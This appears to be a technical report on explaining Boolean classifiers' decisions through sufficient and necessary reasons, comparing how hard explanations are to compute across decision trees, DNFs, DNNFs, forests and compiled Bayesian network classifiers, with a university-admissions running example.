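The lower bounds on the size of DNFs and CNFs were about formulas in general. They also apply to explanations when the formulas are consistent and monotone, because every such formula can be a complete reason. Darwiche and Marquis prove that quantifying a literal gives the weakest formula that implies the original and doesn't depend on the opposite literal. Suppose a class formula is monotone and the instance satisfies every literal in it. The formula doesn't depend on any of the opposite literals, so quantification leaves it unchanged, and the class formula is also the complete reason.

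The office with 20 requirements and two acceptable documents for each is an example of this. An applicant who brings all 40 documents has more than a million sufficient reasons but only 20 necessary ones. If the office instead accepts anyone who brings both documents of at least one pair, the same applicant has only 20 sufficient reasons but more than a million necessary ones.

A decision can have many sufficient reasons and many necessary reasons at once. Suppose an applicant has to satisfy one rule of each kind, with separate documents for the two rules. If she brings all 80 documents, the decision has 20,971,520 sufficient reasons and 1,048,596 necessary ones, while the nested formula has only 80 literals.

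The expander formulas are also monotone, so a decision can have a short list of necessary reasons even though its complete reason has no small DNNF. Compiling complete reasons into d-DNNF to count their models therefore won't always work.

Parity, by contrast, has no DNF or CNF shorter than exponential length, but the complete reason for any one decision is just the instance. Changing any single feature changes the decision, so each feature is a necessary reason by itself and the only sufficient reason consists of all of them. This explanation is short, but it won't give an applicant much insight.

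### Decision trees favour necessary reasons

For decision trees, we know in advance that the list of necessary reasons will stay short. Each leaf of another class gives one clause, and crossing out literals and deleting redundant clauses, as we did for Luna, never adds clauses. Darwiche and Ji conclude that a decision has at most as many necessary reasons as the tree has leaves of other classes. Luna's tree has five "reject" leaves, and she has four necessary reasons.

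Sufficient reasons have no such bound. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) proved that an input can have exponentially many of them even if the tree's depth grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

We can see how this happens in a balanced tree that tests a different feature at every node. Suppose each of the lowest tests has one "admit" leaf and one "reject" leaf, and an applicant has the right value for "admit" at all of them, including those on branches she never reaches. To guarantee her admission, a reason must guarantee it on the branch she takes at the root. It must also either fix the feature tested at the root, so that she can't end up on the other branch, or guarantee admission on the other branch as well. If each branch has s sufficient reasons, the whole tree therefore has s + s². Starting from one reason for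 a single test, we get:

| Depth | Tests | Necessary reasons | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 42 |
| 5 | 31 | 16 | 1,806 |
| 6 | 63 | 32 | 3,263,442 |
| 7 | 127 | 64 | 10,650,056,950,806 |

So a tree that asks each applicant seven questions can have more than ten trillion sufficient reasons for one decision.

The advantage of necessary reasons doesn't extend to decision graphs. Branches can merge in a graph, so many paths may lead to the same leaf, and the number of leaves no longer limits the number of clauses. The rule that accepts any complete pair of documents has an OBDD with 40 decision nodes, but the decision for the applicant with all 40 documents has more than a million necessary reasons.

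### From one list to the other

Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every necessary reason. Otherwise we could change the decision by changing the features in the necessary reason, while leaving intact a sufficient reason that guarantees the original decision. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every necessary reason, and vice versa. Mathematicians call these *minimal hitting sets*, or minimal transversals. Audemard and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Ignatiev and others with showing this duality for explanations.

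For Luna, a hitting set must contain r, since r is a necessary reason on its own. It must also contain a feature from each of e ∨ g, e ∨ w and ¬f ∨ g ∨ w. If it contains e, that hits the first two, and any one of ¬f, g and w hits the third. If it doesn't contain e, it must contain both g and w. This gives her four sufficient reasons.

For a decision tree, we can quickly write down the necessary reasons, but to get the sufficient reasons we have to find all the minimal hitting sets of the necessary ones. There can be exponentially many of these sets, so we can't expect to list them in time polynomial in the size of the tree. A fairer standard is *output-polynomial* time, which is polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. It is a long-standing open question whether minimal hitting sets can be listed in output-polynomial time.

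In 1996, Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published an algorithm that decides whether a list of sufficient reasons and a list of necessary reasons describe the same monotone formula. If they do, some feature must appear often in at least one of the lists, and the algorithm relies on this fact. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is close to polynomial.

To see why, suppose the two lists have N reasons in total, and a fair coin toss for each feature decides whether an applicant agrees with the instance on it. If the complete reason is true for this applicant, she agrees with the instance on every feature of some sufficient reason, and if it is false, she disagrees on every feature of some necessary reason. For a given reason with k features, the probability of this is 2⁻ᵏ. The N probabilities must add up to at least 1, because one of these events always happens, but they would add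 up to less than 1 if every reason had more than log₂ N features. So at least one reason has at most log₂ N features. Every reason in the opposite list shares a feature with it, so one of its features appears in at least 1/log₂ N of the opposite list.

An algorithm that Gurvich and Khachiyan published in 1999 can list the sufficient reasons for a tree's decision in quasi-polynomial time, according to *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023). The algorithm picks a common feature and splits the problem into two cases, one with the feature and one without it. Because the feature is common, at least one case is noticeably smaller than the original problem.

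### Listing reasons from a circuit

A circuit may have too many necessary reasons for us to derive the sufficient reasons from them. Darwiche and Hirth list the sufficient reasons directly from a Decision-DNNF, working up from the leaves. At an AND node, their algorithm combines every reason for one part with every reason for the other. At a node that tests a variable X, it takes the reasons for the branch that matches the instance and adds the instance's value of X to each. It also combines every reason for one branch with every reason for the other, and then deletes any term that contains another.

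The lists of reasons that the algorithm builds inside the circuit can be much longer than the final list. Suppose an office asks existing clients for one document from each of 20 pairs, but asks newcomers for all 40 documents. If a newcomer brings all 40, her only sufficient reason is the full set of documents, because it would also get her accepted if she were an existing client. But the algorithm first lists 1,048,576 reasons on the branch for existing clients, and none of them remains as a separate reason in the final list.

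De Colnet and Marquis show that this waste can't occur when we compute *all* the prime implicants of the classifier, for every possible instance. Each prime implicant of a branch then appears in the final list, either unchanged or with the value of X added, so no intermediate list is longer than the final one. In the example, the final list includes "existing client" with each of the million combinations.

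They also give an algorithm that finds k prime implicants in time polynomial in k and the size of the circuit. Given a partial list, it searches down the circuit for a node where a prime implicant is missing, constructs one there and extends it on the way back up. A user can therefore ask for prime implicants one at a time and stop at any point.

However, most of these prime implicants may be irrelevant to the applicant who wants an explanation. De Colnet and Marquis show that an output-polynomial algorithm for listing the sufficient reasons of a single instance would also settle the open question about hitting sets, even if the classifier is an OBDD or a decision tree. It can thus be harder, relative to the length of the list, to list the prime implicants that apply to one person than to list all of them.

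### The shortest reasons

If a list of reasons is too long, one can compute only the shortest ones. The shortest necessary reasons are easy to compute if the complete reason is OR-decomposable, as it is when it comes from a decision tree, a decision graph or an SDD. Darwiche and Ji first compute the length of the shortest necessary reason for each part of the formula. A literal has length 1. The length for an OR is the sum of its parts' lengths, because the parts share no variables and a clause that follows from the OR needs literals from each part. The length for an AND is the smallest of its parts' lengths.

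Luna's complete reason, as we got it from the decision tree, is

r ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w) ∧ (e ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w)).

The three parts have lengths 1, 3 and 2, so her shortest necessary reason has length 1. The algorithm then deletes every part of an AND that is longer than that AND's shortest part, which leaves r, and multiplies out what remains. The resulting clauses all have the same length, so it never has to compare them for redundancy. Its running time is at most proportional to the size of the formula times the number of shortest necessary reasons.

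For sufficient reasons, we would have to add up the lengths at an AND instead, and this goes wrong because the parts of an AND may share variables. In the CNF

r ∧ (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w),

each clause needs one feature, which suggests a total of four. But three are enough, since e takes care of two clauses. Finding the best overlaps is difficult in general. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a decision tree's decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features.

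There are two practical methods for finding the shortest sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Ji look for reasons with no features, then at most one, then at most two, and stop as soon as they find any. For an AND, they choose a reason for the first part, then look for reasons for the other parts that use no more than the remaining number of features, not counting those already chosen. Audemard and colleagues use a solver for *partial MaxSAT*, in which some clauses are compulsory and as many of the others as possible are satisfied. The compulsory clauses come from the necessary reasons, and each optional clause is satisfied by leaving out one feature. For Luna, the solver can leave out at most two of her five features.

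Even the shortest sufficient reasons can be too numerous to list. Audemard and colleagues prove that a single decision by a decision tree can have exponentially many of them.

A shortest necessary reason has a simple practical meaning if all features have two values. It gives the smallest number of features that one has to change in order to change the decision, and the changes themselves are obvious. Features with more values need more care. In the earlier example of an applicant whom an admissions graph rejects because of her SAT score, her medium GPA, her essay and her interview, the necessary reasons are:

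- failed interview
- SAT below 1450 ∨ failed essay
- medium GPA ∨ failed essay

If she had passed the essay, the graph would have admitted her with a high GPA but still rejected her with a low one, for a different reason. Darwiche and Ji show that each necessary reason has at least one change that works, but one can't tell from the clause alone which change that is, so an applicant who wants advice also needs the new values. Sufficient reasons don't have this problem, because they guarantee the decision for every value of the other features.

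### Measurements from 2021 and 2022

Darwiche and Ji tested their algorithms in 2022 on 15 classifiers. Ten were decision trees they trained on public datasets, and five were decision graphs compiled from Bayesian networks. They explained 13,963 decisions, with a limit of 60 seconds for each. The inputs for the trees came from test data, and those for the graphs were random.

Listing all the sufficient reasons timed out on 2,222 decisions, about 16 percent, while finding only the shortest ones timed out on 37. Listing all the necessary reasons timed out on 19 decisions, all from decision graphs, and finding only the shortest ones never timed out. The table shows the mean number of reasons per decision for eight of the classifiers.

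| Classifier | Sufficient | Shortest sufficient | Necessary | Shortest necessary | Timeouts, all sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (tree) | 2.8 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0 |
| isolet (tree) | 8.9 | 1.5 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 0 |
| spambase (tree) | 35.8 | 4.6 | 16.9 | 4.1 | 0 |
| nomao (tree) | 1,640.8 | 2.4 | 38.6 | 4.3 | 156 |
| fash-mnist (tree) | 1,851.6 | 7.5 | 104.8 | 12.4 | 657 |
| gisette (tree) | 3,288.4 | 95.5 | 31.8 | 7.4 | 486 |
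| andes (graph) | 78.8 | 2.6 | 58.0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| mooring (graph) | 145.4 | 20.9 | 216.3 | 16.2 | 14 |

These means leave out the decisions that timed out, which probably had especially many reasons. The true gap on gisette is therefore likely to be larger than the reported 3,288 sufficient versus 32 necessary reasons. On mooring, there are more necessary reasons on average, but 14 decisions timed out for sufficient reasons and only one for necessary reasons, so the order might reverse if all had finished.

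The adult and isolet trees are clearer evidence that necessary reasons can outnumber sufficient reasons in practice, since no decision timed out on either. The mean number of necessary reasons was higher on six of the 15 classifiers. The bound for decision trees keeps the list of necessary reasons manageable, but it doesn't guarantee that this list is shorter than the list of sufficient reasons.

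Audemard and colleagues had found much larger numbers in 2021. They trained trees with no depth limit on 90 datasets and explained up to 100 decisions per tree. On a dataset of loans, the median decision had about 459 trillion sufficient reasons and 157 necessary ones. In the 12 datasets for which the paper prints results, necessary reasons were also shorter. Their median size was between 2 and 4 features, compared with between 6 and 22 for the sufficient reason computed for each input.

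Both papers print results for adult, compas and spambase, and the numbers are strikingly different:

| Dataset | 2022: nodes | Sufficient (mean) | Necessary (mean) | 2021: nodes | Sufficient (median) | Necessary (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 55 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1,230 | 16 | 13 |
| spambase | 189 | 35.8 | 16.9 | 536 | 15,712 | 50 |
| adult | 726 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 12,934 | not reported | 201 |

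The median for the adult dataset is missing because counting exceeded the 100-second time limit for 203 of 1,000 decisions. At least one decision had more than 10²⁵ sufficient reasons.

Darwiche and Ji used pruned trees, from which the learning algorithm removes branches that contribute little. Pruning is probably the main cause of the difference, although the two studies also used different learning algorithms and treated categorical features differently. The smaller trees weren't noticeably less accurate than the larger ones, scoring 86 percent against 81 on adult, 71 against 66 on compas, and about 92 for both on spambase. So it is worth checking whether a smaller tree would do before looking for a better way to present trillions of reasons.

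### When a list is too long to read

One may also have to explain a large classifier as it is. Audemard and colleagues show a handwritten digit whose classification has 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. Two of the reasons they display share few pixels, so a person who saw only one would have a poor idea of the rest.

They suggest summarising the list by two sets of features. The *necessary features*, which we earlier called necessary characteristics, are those that each form a necessary reason alone. The *relevant features* are those that appear in at least one sufficient reason. For a decision tree, one can find both sets in polynomial time without listing the reasons. A feature is relevant exactly when it appears in some necessary reason, so the short list of necessary reasons is enough to find all the relevant features. Another digit has more than 19 million sufficient reasons, but only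 6 necessary and 94 relevant features.

A finer summary is the share of sufficient reasons that contain a given feature, which Audemard and colleagues call the feature's *explanatory importance*. To compute it, they turn the necessary reasons into a formula that has one model for each sufficient reason, compile it into a d-DNNF and count the models. The compilation can take exponential time, but the median time was at most a second for 87 of the 90 datasets. They can then colour each pixel in an image of a digit by its importance.

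Their definition also allows us to count necessary reasons instead of sufficient ones, and for Luna this changes the ranking:

| Feature | Share of sufficient reasons | Share of necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|
| r (rich hometown) | 4/4 | 1/4 |
| e (passed the exam) | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| g (good grades) | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| w (work experience) | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| ¬f (applied before) | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Her hometown comes first in one column and joint last in the other. It appears in only one necessary reason because changing it alone can change the decision, which makes any longer clause containing it redundant. The most decisive feature can therefore appear in only a small share of the necessary reasons. A summary like this should also report the lengths of the necessary reasons, or at least list separately the features that can change the decision on their own.

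## How must the classifier be written for an explanation to be quick to find?

An applicant who wants to know why the classifier admitted or rejected her may need only one sufficient reason. A simple procedure finds one for any classifier, without computing the complete reason or any list of reasons. How long the procedure takes depends on the form of the classifier's formula.

### Dropping features one at a time

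We start with the applicant's full description, which certainly guarantees the decision. Then we go through her features and ask of each whether the others that we still have would guarantee the decision without it. If they would, we drop it for good. Otherwise we keep it. For Luna, with the features in alphabetical order, this gives:

| Feature tried | What would remain | Still enough? | Result |
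|---|---|---|---|
| e | ¬f ∧ g ∧ r ∧ w | yes | drop e |
| ¬f | g ∧ r ∧ w | yes | drop ¬f |
| g | r ∧ w | no | keep g |
| r | g ∧ w | no | keep r |
| w | g ∧ r | no | keep w |

The procedure ends with g ∧ r ∧ w, one of her four sufficient reasons. If we try the features in reverse order, we get e ∧ ¬f ∧ r instead.

One pass over the n features, with one test each, is enough because if a set of features doesn't guarantee the decision, no subset of it does either. A feature that we had to keep therefore stays necessary after we drop others. We can reach any sufficient reason this way by trying to drop the features outside it first. The result is always minimal but not always the shortest. For the formula x ∨ (y ∧ z) and an input where all three variables are true, dropping x first leaves y ∧ z, although x alone is sufficient.

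A similar procedure finds one necessary reason. We start with every feature free to change, then consider the features one at a time, fixing each one if changes to the other free features could still flip the decision. For Luna, alphabetical order leaves only r free, and reverse order leaves e and g, which gives the necessary reason e ∨ g.

*Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) applies both procedures to classifiers in the forms that this report compares. *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2022) points out that the idea behind them already appears in a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant and is used to find minimal sets of contradictory constraints.

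### Admissions need one test and rejections another

The only step that can take long is checking whether the remaining features are enough. As we saw, a term t guarantees admission exactly when the formula for admitted applicants becomes valid once we fix the features in t. Similarly, t guarantees rejection exactly when the formula becomes inconsistent. So we need a quick validity test to explain admissions and a quick consistency test to explain rejections. The earlier table of operations tells us which forms have them:

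| Form of the formula for admitted applicants | One reason for an admission | One reason for a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| NNF | hard | hard |
| CNF | quick | hard |
| DNF | hard | quick |
| DNNF | hard | quick |
| d-DNNF, SDD, OBDD | quick | quick |
| Decision tree | quick | quick |
| PI, IP | quick | quick |

The table also holds for necessary reasons, because they need the same tests with the opposite answers.

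We have already met the quick test for CNF, which is whether the term shares a literal with every clause. With a DNF, a term guarantees rejection if it contradicts every term of the DNF. Take the applicant who is like Luna but doesn't come from a rich hometown, and the four-term DNF

(e ∧ f ∧ g) ∨ (e ∧ f ∧ w) ∨ (e ∧ ¬f ∧ r) ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w).

Her ¬f contradicts the first two terms, and her ¬r contradicts the last two. We can drop e, g and w, but not ¬f or ¬r, so the reason for her rejection is again ¬f ∧ ¬r.

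Finding a sufficient reason for a CNF or DNF classifier, marked "hard" in the table, is hard whatever procedure we use. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a construction that takes any CNF α, adds a new feature z, and adds a clause requiring at least one feature, z included, to be false. An applicant with every feature violates that clause, so the classifier rejects her. If α is inconsistent, the classifier rejects everyone, and the only sufficient reason for her rejection is the empty term. If α is consistent, the classifier accepts some applicant without z, so any sufficient reason for her rejection must mention at least one feature. Any method that finds a single sufficient reason would therefore also decide whether α is consistent, which is an NP-complete problem. For a DNF, we add a term that requires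 every feature, so the classifier accepts an applicant who has them all. The empty term is then a sufficient reason for her acceptance exactly when the original DNF is valid.

The forms that are quick on both sides use different methods. With a decision tree, we follow the matching branch at each test on a feature that t fixes, and both branches at every other test. The term guarantees admission if all the leaves we reach are labelled "admit". With a d-DNNF, we can get the answer from the model count, as explained earlier.

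According to Huang and colleagues, an earlier result on finding one sufficient reason applied only to forms where forgetting is also quick, which excluded d-DNNF, SDD and OBDD. Their result requires only that checking consistency, checking validity and conditioning be quick. It applies to some forms that are not special cases of d-DNNF, such as the extended affine decision trees mentioned earlier.

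They also include a restricted kind of CNF. In a *Horn* CNF, each clause has at most one unnegated literal, which makes consistency easy to check. A CNF is *renamable Horn* if it becomes Horn when we replace some features by their opposites. The admissions CNF is renamable Horn. If we describe applicants by "failed the exam", "poor grades", "no rich hometown" and "no work experience", and leave f as it is, every clause has at most one unnegated literal. So the "hard" entry for CNF doesn't affect this classifier.

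Huang and colleagues trained decision trees on 11 public datasets and compiled them into d-DNNFs and SDDs. Listing all the sufficient and necessary reasons for a decision took less than 0.2 seconds in every case. SDDs were faster because a valid or inconsistent SDD shrinks to a single node, which makes validity and inconsistency immediate to check. But the largest d-DNNF had only 484 nodes, and decision trees can be explained without compiling them, so we can't infer much from these times about larger classifiers.

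### Keeping a formula for each class

The difficulty with DNF disappears if we have one DNF for the admitted applicants and another for the rejected ones. Negating the admissions CNF gives a DNF for the rejected applicants:

(¬e ∧ ¬g) ∨ (¬e ∧ ¬r) ∨ (¬e ∧ ¬w) ∨ (¬f ∧ ¬r) ∨ (f ∧ ¬g ∧ ¬w).

To check that e ∧ g ∧ r guarantees admission, we only have to check that it contradicts every term here, so we no longer need a validity test.

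Huang and colleagues prove this for any number of classes. A term guarantees a class if it is inconsistent with the formula of every other class, so checking a term takes only conditioning and a consistency test, both of which are fast on a DNNF. One DNNF per class is therefore enough to find an explanation quickly, although a single DNNF helps only with explaining rejections.

The second formula can be much larger than the first. In the office that accepts either of two documents for each of 20 requirements, the DNF for rejected applicants has 20 terms, but the DNF for accepted ones has more than a million. In this example, though, both classes have a short DNNF. That isn't always true. As we saw with expander graphs, one class can have a short DNNF while every DNNF for the other is exponentially large.

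The result also requires every input to satisfy exactly one of the formulas. *Decision sets* learned from data may not meet this condition. They have a DNF for each class, but an applicant may satisfy the rules of two classes or of none, and a default rule often classifies those who satisfy none. With two classes, a DNF for "admit" plus a default of "reject" is a single DNF, so explaining admissions is hard again. Checking that two DNFs don't overlap is easy, since each term of one must contradict each term of the other. Checking that together they cover every applicant is a validity test, so it is coNP-complete, but we only have to do it once for each classifier.

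### Nine questions and seven kinds of classifier

Finding one sufficient reason is one of nine queries that Audemard and colleagues use to compare classifiers. The first three in the table below are for explaining a decision, and the other six are for checking whether the classifier behaves as expected. The third column gives the answers for Luna's admission or for the class of admitted applicants. The last column shows for which class each query is quick if we have a DNF for the admitted applicants. Its entries follow from the shape of a DNF.

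| Query | What it asks | Answer in the example | Quick from a DNF for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerating minimum-cardinality explanations | Which inputs in the same class have the fewest features, all of them features that this applicant has? | a repeat applicant with only e and r | admissions |
| Deriving one prime implicant explanation | What is one sufficient reason? | e ∧ g ∧ r | rejections |
| Enumerating counterfactual explanations | Which inputs in the other class differ in the fewest features? | Luna without a rich hometown | rejections |
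| Counting the instances of a class | How many are there? | 12 | neither |
| Enumerating the instances of a class | Which are they? | the 12 admissible applicants | admissions |
| Identifying mandatory or forbidden features | Which features do all members have, or none? | no such features | admissions |
| Identifying irrelevant features | Which features never affect membership? | no such features | neither |
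| Identifying monotone features | Which features can never cost a member her place? | e, g, r and w, but not f | neither |
| Measuring closeness to a prototype | In how many features does the most distant member of the class differ from this one? | 3 | admissions |

Audemard and colleagues prove that all nine are tractable for decision trees. For the three enumeration queries, this means that the wait for each further answer is polynomial. For the six other kinds of classifier that they study, none of the nine is tractable unless P = NP. These are DNFs, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network with yes-or-no inputs. (A *decision list* is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides. A *random forest* takes a majority vote among decision trees, and *boosted trees* take a weighted vote.)

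The result for decision trees is consistent with the earlier one that it is NP-complete to decide whether a decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features, because a minimum-cardinality explanation need not be a sufficient reason. It counts only the features that an applicant has and treats all the others as absent. For Luna it consists of e and r, which are not a sufficient reason, because a first-time applicant with only those two is rejected. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is not one of the nine queries.

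The proof for forests and neural networks uses the fact that they can represent any CNF. The admissions CNF has five clauses. For each clause, we build a small tree that votes "admit" if the applicant satisfies it, and we add four trees that always vote "reject". A majority of the nine trees votes "admit" only if all five clause trees do, so the forest makes the same decisions as the CNF. A neural network needs one hidden unit for each clause and an output unit that fires only if all the hidden units do. In a decision list, each clause becomes a rule such as "if she failed the exam and lacks good grades, reject", and the last rule admits everyone else. A quick method for finding explanations for any of these classifiers would therefore also work for CNFs.

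Random forests can also represent DNFs. For the four-term DNF, we use one tree per term and three trees that always vote "admit", so a single satisfied term gives "admit" four of the seven votes. Explaining a random forest's decision is therefore hard in general, whether it is an admission or a rejection.

### Is a DNF really as bad as a random forest?

A DNF and a random forest both score zero in the count of nine queries, even though we just explained a DNF's rejection in a few steps. This is possible because Audemard and colleagues require a query to be quick for both classes. Their proof for DNF relies on this requirement because it turns a hard question about a CNF's rejections into one about a DNF's admissions.

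If we treat the two classes separately, six of the nine queries are quick to answer from a DNF for one of them. For example, with a DNF for the accepted class, we can find the accepted applicants nearest to a rejected one by counting how many literals of each term she violates and picking the terms with the lowest count. This may be the query that matters most to her, since it tells her what she would have to change. Finding the rejected applicants nearest to Luna, who is accepted, is hard because we would have to contradict every term at once with as few changes as possible.

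With a DNF for each class, we can answer these six queries for both classes. We can also easily identify irrelevant and monotone features. To check whether someone can be rejected because she is applying for the first time, we fix ¬f in the DNF for admitted applicants and f in the DNF for rejected applicants, then look for two terms, one from each DNF, that don't contradict each other. Here e ∧ r and ¬g ∧ ¬w are such a pair. They describe a repeat applicant who is admitted but would be rejected as a first-time applicant. This method doesn't directly help us count.

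The score of zero is correct under the paper's definition, but it does not separate explaining rejections from explaining admissions, a difference that matters in practice. If only rejected applicants can demand an explanation, a DNF describing the admitted applicants may be enough for an office.

### What if we use a solver anyway?

An NP-hardness result concerns the worst cases in a family of classifiers. In the forests used in the proof, almost half of the trees vote the same way for every applicant. Nobody would get such a forest from training data, so the proof doesn't show that the forests people do train are hard to explain.

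One can still run the deletion procedure by handing each test to a SAT solver, a program that searches for an input that satisfies a CNF. Solvers are fast on many practical instances, although no known method is fast on all instances. Finding one sufficient reason takes at most one solver call per feature. Audemard and colleagues consider this approach reasonable for classifiers such as forests, where the queries are already hard. A decision tree does not need a solver, because the direct algorithms are fast. Audemard and colleagues leave it to future experiments to determine how hard the nine queries are in practice.

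I would expect the answer to depend on the query.

Finding a sufficient reason for a classifier with 50 features takes at most 50 solver calls, each answering a yes-or-no question of the kind solvers are designed for. Counting the members of a class is #P-hard and has no such shortcut. Even if a solver has been fast on other classifiers, there is no guarantee it will be fast on the next one, where a single call might take hours.

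The hardness results are also limited to families of classifiers that can represent every function of the features, as Audemard and colleagues point out. Learning programs usually work with narrower families, such as decision lists whose rules have at most a few conditions each, and the queries could be easier for those.

### Translating one kind of classifier into another

Instead of using a solver, we can rewrite the classifier once in a form that makes the tests quick, provided that the new formula isn't too large. *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) shows which of eleven kinds of classifier and formula can be translated into which others without an exponential increase in size. Among these eleven, whenever small equivalents exist, we can also compute them in polynomial time.

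We can translate each of the following into the next, but not back:

- decision trees
- CNFs, and likewise DNFs
- random forests
- boosted trees
- neural networks with yes-or-no inputs

Converting a forest back into a DNF or a decision tree can make it far larger. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote, admitting anyone who has at least 11 of 21 features. A forest can do this with 21 trees of one test each. A DNF needs a term for every set of 11 features, which makes 352,716 terms, and a decision tree needs at least that many "admit" leaves.

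Boosted trees are more compact than forests because their votes can have very unequal weights. A forest can imitate a tree of weight 8 with eight copies of it, but 30 trees with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on would need more than a billion copies. De Colnet and Marquis use an older result on weighted votes to show that no translation avoids this growth in general. Neural networks can be more compact still. A two-layer network can compute the parity of n inputs with a number of units proportional to n, but boosted trees need exponential size.

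DNNF doesn't fit into this order. Parity has a short DNNF, so some DNNFs have no small equivalent among forests or boosted trees. In the other direction, we can turn an expander CNF with k clauses into a forest of 2k − 1 small trees, as above, and every DNNF for that forest is exponentially large. The same therefore holds for d-DNNFs, OBDDs and decision trees, so no compiler can turn every random forest into one of these forms at a reasonable size.

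Results also carry over between kinds of classifier on the map. A quick method for neural networks would work for every classifier that can be translated into one. Since the nine queries are hard for forests, de Colnet and Marquis conclude that they are also hard for boosted trees and neural networks. Most of the translations take linear time, so they are practical.

A particular classifier can still be easy to compile. The majority vote over 21 features has an OBDD with only 121 decision nodes.

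### Compiling a Bayesian network classifier

Zhang and Darwiche published a compiler for Bayesian network classifiers in March 2026. Such a classifier describes how the class influences the features, often through hidden variables, and picks the most probable class for each input. The compiler handles any number of classes. For a given class, it first builds an AND-decomposable formula for the *negative* instances, the inputs that the classifier puts in some other class, and then negates this formula.

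The compiler avoids trying every input by noticing when the remaining features can't matter. It arranges the features in a tree in which certain edges separate the features into two groups, u and v. The hidden variables s on such an edge carry all the influence between v and the rest, meaning the class and u. For class i and a rival class j, the compiler fixes the features in u and computes, for each value of s,

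Δₛ = P(i, u, s) − P(j, u, s).

Once we also know v, the lead of class i over class j is the sum of Δₛ · P(v | s) over all values of s. Since P(v | s) is never negative, class i can't beat class j if every Δₛ is zero or negative, and the compiler can record u as negative without looking at v. If every Δₛ is positive for every rival, class i wins whatever v is, and the compiler can also stop. For example, if s has two values with leads of −0.03 and −0.01, the compiler can record u as negative. If the leads are 0.02 and −0.01, the outcome may depend on v, and the compiler moves on to more features.

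Whenever it has to continue, it joins the values fixed so far by AND to a formula for the remaining features. The two parts share no features, so the result is AND-decomposable. An OR then combines the different cases. Negating the finished formula gives an OR-decomposable formula for class i, which lets us compute the complete reason in linear time. The formula before negation is a DNNF for all the other classes together, which the deletion procedure needs to find one sufficient reason for class i.

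The running time is exponential in a *width* that depends on the network and on the arrangement of the features. For the andes network with 22 features, this width averages 27.7, compared with 40 for computing the class of every input separately. If all the variables have two values, this difference of 12.3 means about 5,000 times less work.

Zhang and Darwiche compared their compiler with the previous best one, from 2019, on 554 problems from five networks, with up to 30 features and a limit of four hours per problem. The new compiler finished 492 and the old one 166. They also give times and sizes for four harder problems on the andes network, each with 22 features and a different class variable:

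| Class variable | Time, 2019 | Time, 2026 | Nodes, 2019 | Nodes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 11,708 s | 12 s | 47 | 5 |
| CNBG | 24,374 s | 30 s | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 26,614 s | 1,936 s | 5,454 | 2,894 |
| VKE | 27,495 s | 262 s | 2,107 | 1,725 |

The speedup ranges from about 14 times to almost 1,000 times. The formulas are also smaller, though only modestly for three of the four. All are far smaller than a list of the inputs they describe. For CNBG, a formula with 2,453 nodes describes a class of 1,719,892 inputs, out of 4,194,304 possible inputs.

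All 554 problems have two classes because the older compiler can't handle more. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how the time grows with the number of classes, although handling several classes is one of the new method's main advances. After four hours, 62 problems with at most 30 features remained unsolved.

### How far compilation reaches

The number of features is a poor guide to how hard a classifier is to compile. Huang and colleagues trained a decision tree on a dataset with 4,702 features, yet the tree's d-DNNF has 22 nodes because the tree tests only a few of those features.

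Researchers have also compiled *binarized* neural networks, whose weights and signals are mostly limited to +1 and −1. According to de Colnet and Marquis, Shi and colleagues (2020) compiled such networks into OBDDs and SDDs, which they used to compute how robust a network's decisions are to changes in the input. The network for handwritten zeros and ones in Darwiche's tutorial has 256 inputs, many more than the Bayesian networks above, but it only has to tell two digits apart. For random forests, Zhang and Darwiche point to a method that Ji and Darwiche published in 2026. Some forests have no small DNNF, and whether a forest can be compiled depends less on its size than on how the votes of its trees interact.

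## Which classifiers have a short explanation for every input?

So far, we have mostly measured the length of whole formulas. An applicant who receives a single sufficient reason cares more about how many features it contains. Some classifiers have a reason with only a few features for every possible applicant, while for others even the shortest reason is long for some applicants.

*Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, IJCAI 2025) defines a classifier as interpretable if every decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features, for some small k. The definition does not require that a program can find that reason quickly. According to the paper, decision trees of small depth are the only commonly used models that qualify. Linear classifiers, random forests, decision lists and neural networks may all need reasons whose size is proportional to n, the total number of features.

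### The criterion

A *k-DNF* is a DNF with at most k literals in each term. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for a classifier with yes-or-no features, every decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features exactly when the inputs the classifier accepts and the inputs it rejects can each be described by a k-DNF.

Suppose both k-DNFs exist. Any admitted applicant satisfies a term of the first one. That term guarantees her admission, and dropping any literals it doesn't need leaves a sufficient reason with at most k features. The same argument applies to rejected applicants and the second DNF. Conversely, suppose every decision has such a reason. We take one for each admitted applicant and join them by OR. Every admitted applicant satisfies the resulting formula and no rejected applicant does, so it is a k-DNF for the admitted class. The same construction gives a k-DNF for the rejected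 class.

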